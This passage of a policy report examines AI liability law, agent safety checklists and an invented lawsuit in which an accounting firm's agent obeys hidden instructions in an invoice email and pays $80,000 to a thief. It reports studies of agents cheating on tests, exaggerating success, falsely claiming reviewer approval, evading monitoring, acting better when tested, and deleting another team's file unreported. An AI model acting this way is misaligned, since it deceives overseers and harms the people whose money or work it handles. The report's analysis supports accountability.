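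Strict liability can encourage fewer precautions than negligence. In the earlier invented example, the checklist costs $2 million a year and leaves $10 million of expected harm, while the checklist and the further step together cost $5 million and leave $4 million of expected harm. Suppose the law requires the checklist, and the developer expects to pay a share q of all remaining harm, however careful it was. Its yearly cost in millions of dollars is 2 + 10q with the checklist alone and 5 + 4q with both steps, so adding the further step is cheaper only if q is above 0.5. Under ordinary negligence, the threshold is 0.3 because a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining harm.

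If q is 0.4, the developer would therefore take both steps under negligence but only the checklist under strict liability. If better access to evidence raised q to 0.6, it would take both steps under strict liability too. This assumes that every accident results from a defect, which a European claimant would have to prove in their own case. Whether the European system makes AI safer thus depends partly on how easily injured people can prove their claims.

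### The AI Liability Directive and what its withdrawal left

The product directive compensates individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Stolen money probably doesn't count as damaged property, so the people whose bank accounts the AI model emptied would probably have to prove fault under national law.

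The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims alongside the revised product directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect member states and the European Parliament to agree on it.

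This leaves each country's fault rules in place. The account-holders might find it easier to get the developer's records in one country than in another. National courts will decide how far following a standard shows that the developer was careful. The European Student Think Tank's *Closing the gap* (2025) described the proposal as a chance to close a gap in victims' protection. The proposal's withdrawal matters most for purely financial losses and for harm to businesses, because an injured individual can often use the product directive instead.

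### Burdens on companies and missing evidence

Companies have some reason to think the system demands too much. They may have to pay for standards, assessments and records, and still be liable even if they do everything correctly. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance "heavier than expected". A small developer may also struggle to monitor every product it can still update.

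The law offers smaller companies some relief. They can use a simpler quality-management system, and a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree not to reclaim compensation from them. The expense of compliance is a good argument for clearer standards and lighter paperwork, but not necessarily for immunity, which would only move the cost of an accident to the person who was hurt.

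Injured people, by contrast, complain that they may lack the evidence to win. They normally have to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A claimant can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, but must first sue and present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider the company's trade secrets. Someone who knows only that an AI system gave a harmful answer may struggle to show that the claim is plausible.

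The directive partly addresses this problem. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. A court can also order the company to present complicated records in an understandable form. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only needs to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

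These rules could make European claims easier to prove than American claims over approved medical devices, which judges often dismissed before patients saw the manufacturer's records. But a court cannot order a company to disclose records it never kept. The AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems keep logs would help, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

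## AI agents: what passing a checklist shows and how a lawsuit would treat it

The EU's first AI standard covers how a company manages quality, not how well its AI system works. Most checklists for AI agents have the same limitation. They list many tasks for developers and deployers but rarely specify how often an agent may fail and still pass. An agent that reads email and makes payments could therefore satisfy every item and still give away a client's money.

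### What the checklists require

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework mostly lists tasks for an organisation. For example, executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and someone should be able "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that doesn't work as intended. The item closest to a pass mark requires evidence that a system's remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", but NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

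ISO/IEC 42001 works similarly. A company must assign responsibilities, assess how its AI system could affect people, document how it tests the system and keep event logs while the system is in use. The company chooses its own test criteria and can leave out a listed control if it explains why.

Both documents predate the wide use of AI agents. NIST has since started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov, its priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury thinks this work could influence government purchasing and how companies check their suppliers.

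Much of NIST's work on agents so far is preliminary. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how organisations identify agents and authorise their actions. A November draft from NIST (2026) classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them. These documents may help a developer, but neither is a test that an agent can pass or fail.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is the nearest thing to a federal checklist for agents. Its ten voluntary practices include "Monitor for Unexpected Activity" and "Notify Government". They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit deployers. They cover incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without instructions from anyone, which excludes cases where an agent obeys an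 attacker's instructions.

Singapore's framework for agents is more specific about design. The government launched it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). Its recommendations include giving an agent only the access it needs, connecting it only to trusted servers and running its code in an isolated "sandbox", according to Mondaq. Fintech News Singapore reports that it also recommends human approval for irreversible actions "such as making payments". The framework is voluntary, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

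The items in these documents fall into three groups:

| Type of item | Examples | What completing it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Executive responsibility, assigned roles, a record of risks | Someone was in charge and considered the risks |
| Design | Limited access, human approval of payments, sandboxes, logs | The agent had certain limits when someone checked |
| Measured performance | Testing before release, regular safety evaluations | The company tested the agent, but not that the agent did well |

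None of these items has a pass mark, unlike a car's fuel-leak test, which limits how much fuel can leak. If an item only requires a company to run a test, the company meets it by running the test, whatever the result.

A single pass mark would be hard to set, because an error rate that is acceptable for an agent that sorts email could be far too high for one that makes payments. Testers also have to decide what counts as an error. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra model used a chess program in all 20 attempts at a test of its chess ability. Once Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are few, but the difference is large, so a cheating rate may partly reflect how clearly the tester wrote the rules.

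Design items are easier to check, because the agent either can or can't make a payment without approval. But they also leave important details open, such as which payments need approval and what the approver sees.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

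| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, so one certificate could cover both the best and the worst of these models.

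The tracker doesn't record which developers followed which checklist, so it can't show whether checklists reduce cheating. Its estimates are also too imprecise to make small differences in rank reliable. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the items are. The company pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

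Serious misconduct may be rarer in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used agents to write software. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe exaggeration of success each occurred in about 2% of sessions, or around 170. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, so a company that requires approval needs to record it somewhere the agent can't write to.

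Telling an AI agent not to cheat usually reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to cheat. A deployer could therefore write such rules into its agent's instructions, tick the relevant checklist item, and still have an agent that breaks them.

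Cheating also makes performance tests misleading. Without instructions against cheating, the models in that study passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. NIST describes a similar problem where agents pass a test by finding information they wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. A pass mark based on such scores could favour a model that is good at finding the answers.

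Cheating is also hard to count accurately. The British government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may miss some. All five models the institute tested cheated, and when it asked them about their conduct afterwards, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An agent's own account is therefore weak evidence of compliance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a partial solution by planting opportunities to cheat and having a program detect when agents take them, without human or AI judges.

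Some checklist items would help if companies carried them out properly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents exceeded their authority or deceived people. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But someone also has to act on the warnings, which Target failed to do during its 2013 data breach.

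Independent experts may also conclude that a company's safety documents prove less than they seem to. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developer did not intend. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR wrote that its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The auditors that Illinois's new law requires won't have to make this kind of judgement.

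### Why agents outgrow a fixed list

A checklist describes an agent at one moment, and the model inside it may soon change. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on three Google models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Two of them, released six days apart, cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. A deployer that switched from the second model to the first would more than double its agent's cheating rate on this test, even if its risk-management documents stayed the same.

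Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. These models misbehaved less but more often said they were being tested, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. This makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

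Finally, companies put agents in situations that a checklist was not written to cover. Many companies now run teams of agents that share their work, while a typical safety test examines one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

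Rejecting dishonest work, the obvious precaution, did little to stop the cheating from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Vaid's results suggest that a company also needs to keep other agents from seeing the cheat. A future checklist could require that, but only because someone had first tested whether rejection worked.

### An invented lawsuit over an $80,000 payment

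Suppose an accounting firm uses an office agent to read suppliers' emails and pay its clients' bills. One email looks like an ordinary invoice but contains hidden text listing a new bank account for the supplier. The agent uses that account and sends $80,000 of a client's money to a thief.

The developer followed the NIST framework and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The accounting firm followed Singapore's framework. It named a manager responsible for the agent, kept logs and required human approval for payments above $100,000, a limit it chose itself. Neither company had someone phone the supplier before the first payment to a new bank account went out.

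Suppose such a hold would cost the firm $5,000 a year in staff time and prevent nearly all thefts of this kind. Suppose also that without it, the firm has a 10% chance each year of losing $80,000, which is an expected loss of $8,000 a year. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the hold because it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The developer could also have built the hold into the product for every customer, perhaps more cheaply.

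Neither company could easily call the attack unforeseeable. In a public contest described by Gray Swan (2025), participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models misbehave and succeeded about 62,000 times. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated the hijacking of a system as foreseeable.

The client's losses are purely financial, which creates a legal problem before the jury considers either checklist. The accounting firm is easier to sue because the client has a contract with it, and Choi points out that the usual limits on claims for financial loss don't apply to professional malpractice. The client has no contract with the developer, and Yale law professor Ramakrishnan confirms in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss.

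Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a narrower duty for developers to take care not to release agents that commit fraud or other serious wrongs. He relies partly on a New York case that let fraud victims sue an investment bank for supervising an employee carelessly. But even the new duty might not help this client, because the thief committed the fraud. A human bookkeeper who fell for the same email would not have committed a crime.

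If the claims go ahead, Hurwitz and Lu's seven questions help to show what the checklists are worth:

| Question | Answer in this lawsuit |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Negligence, so evidence of careful conduct is relevant |
| What does the standard help to prove? | The companies' care, or a misleading promise if the developer advertised its certificate as proof that the agent was safe |
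| Who wrote it? | A US agency, an international standards body and Singapore's government, not just the companies' own trade |
| Does it fit the defendant and the risk? | Singapore's framework covers deployers and payments, while the ISO certificate covers the developer's management |
| Was it current? | The 2023 documents predate much of the evidence about attacks on agents |
| Will it help the jury? | Yes, if an expert applies each relevant item to the agent instead of just listing certificates |
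| Does a statute give it extra force? | Not under the default rules, though a legislature could change this |

How well the checklist fit the risk would probably matter most. Singapore's framework specifically mentions payments, so the client could argue that the firm's $100,000 limit defeated the purpose of human approval. The firm could reply that its staff can't carefully review every small bill, and that people who approve hundreds of payments a day stop looking closely. Both arguments are reasonable, and the framework doesn't settle which is right.

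The legal effect of compliance would then shape the result:

| Effect of compliance | Claim against the accounting firm | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The client has a good chance, because the missing hold was cheap | Uncertain, because the client must first establish a duty |
| Rebuttable presumption | Probably the same result, since the client can use the missing hold to show carelessness | The same uncertainty about duty, with slightly more to prove |
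| Complete defence | The negligence claim fails, though a contract claim might survive | The negligence claim fails |

If compliance is only evidence, a verdict for the client would give other accounting firms a strong reason to add the hold. Making compliance a complete defence would remove that reason, as in the earlier numerical example.

A law that protected only the developer would leave the accounting firm with the loss. The firm might then demand a safer agent, and some models resist attacks much better than others. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's tests, says that 15 attacks using hidden instructions had a 2.3% chance of at least one success against the most resistant model and a 94.3% chance against the least. But a small firm may not know that such tests exist, or which model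 its supplier uses.

### When the failure is itself evidence of carelessness

The client may struggle to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan points out that many experts who could explain it have worked for AI companies, hold shares in them or depend on them for access to models. He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a case would go to the jury without expert evidence of carelessness if the injured person shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could find for the injured person but wouldn't have to.

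Courts already allow something similar in other cases. Many states treat a product's obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect. In negligence cases, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. The first covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as fraud. This definition probably wouldn't help the client, for the same reason as before. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. It probably would help, because most people would expect a payment agent not to follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

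The doctrine would give the developer a strong reason to explain its procedures to the jury rather than wait for the client to find a flaw in them. Its NIST and ISO documents could still persuade jurors that it had been careful. If compliance were a complete defence, the doctrine would not help the client.

Careful developers' agents malfunction too. If even the most resistant models sometimes follow hidden instructions, one theft is weak evidence that the developer was careless. It is stronger evidence if the agent used a model that fell for almost any attack. To account for this, courts could let the developer present its model's test results alongside its competitors', which would also give developers a reason to outperform their competitors on such tests.

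Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties, after a catastrophe, for developers that lacked a precaution a comparable developer was using. The penalties would apply only if the missing precaution was a plausible cause of the harm. This would go further than *The T.J. Hooper*, which treats another company's precaution only as evidence. It would also discourage developers from doing only what a checklist requires, because one developer's new safeguard would immediately increase the legal risk for comparable developers that lacked it.

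### What if nobody agrees on safe practice?

The malfunction doctrine helps a case reach the jury, but jurors still need some idea of what a careful developer does. They may not find a clear answer because, as Choi points out, software has no agreed safe practice. But he sees some hope for AI, since the relatively few leading companies use similar methods.

He also explains that, in the meantime, courts could expect a reasonable developer to know the techniques in common use, but not to adopt cutting-edge research that isn't yet established in practice. In the email case, a new method of training models to resist hidden instructions might count as cutting-edge, but phoning a supplier before paying a new account would not, because it requires no new technology.

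People who disagree about the best method may still agree on the worst ones. Choi notes that the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to list bad cybersecurity practices, and suggests doing the same for AI. For agents, the list might include letting an agent pay a new account because of an email, or letting it edit its own logs. Doing anything on the list would be good evidence of carelessness. Because avoiding everything on it would prove little, the list could raise the minimum level of safety without giving developers an excuse to stop there.

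### Does documentation lower liability?

Companies often hear that good records will protect them in court. Fryc makes this argument about the NIST and ISO standards, and Pillsbury reports that many organisations treat the NIST framework as their "lodestar". Records can show that a company considered a danger and made a sensible decision, but they can also show which company was at fault.

As in the bank-account case, though, records also show what a company knew. Suppose the developer in the email case had tested its agent and found that it followed 9% of hidden instructions. If the developer warned customers not to let the agent pay new accounts without verifying them first, the record would help the developer and hurt an accounting firm that ignored the warning. If the developer did nothing, the client could use the same record as its best evidence.

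Skipping the test would not necessarily reduce the developer's legal risk. Hidden instructions are a well-known danger, so the client could argue that any competent developer would have tested for them. Developers have a stronger incentive not to look for dangers that few people know about, because an injured person would struggle to show that the developer should have found them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits, because society depends on AI companies to discover new risks.

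He suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for or disclose harms their models cause, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He thinks the law must also require developers to investigate risks and must give independent experts or officials the power to check their work. His argument supports making a checklist compulsory, but not treating compliance with it as a defence.

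### Products, services and the *Garcia* settlement

A claimant who can't prove carelessness may prefer to sue over a defective product. But Choi questions whether AI counts as a product when teams of people continually manage it, because that makes it look more like a service. An office agent that runs on its developer's servers and changes every few weeks is a good example.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. Her case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was one of the first major lawsuits over a general-purpose AI model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as inadequate age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed.

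By that reasoning, the lack of a hold on payments to new accounts could be a design defect. But this probably wouldn't help the accounting firm's client, because product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses. Whether the design is defective matters more when an agent injures someone, for instance by ordering the wrong medicine. Good results on a test for that kind of error would then usually help the developer more than its ISO certificate.

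The *Garcia* ruling gives other courts limited guidance. A trial judge's decisions don't bind other judges, and this one was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, not whether they were true. In January 2026 the defendants, who included Google, agreed to settle this and several similar lawsuits. The settlement set no precedent, and no jury decided whether the company's precautions had been reasonable. If AI companies keep settling their most serious cases, courts will have few chances to decide how much a safety checklist should count.
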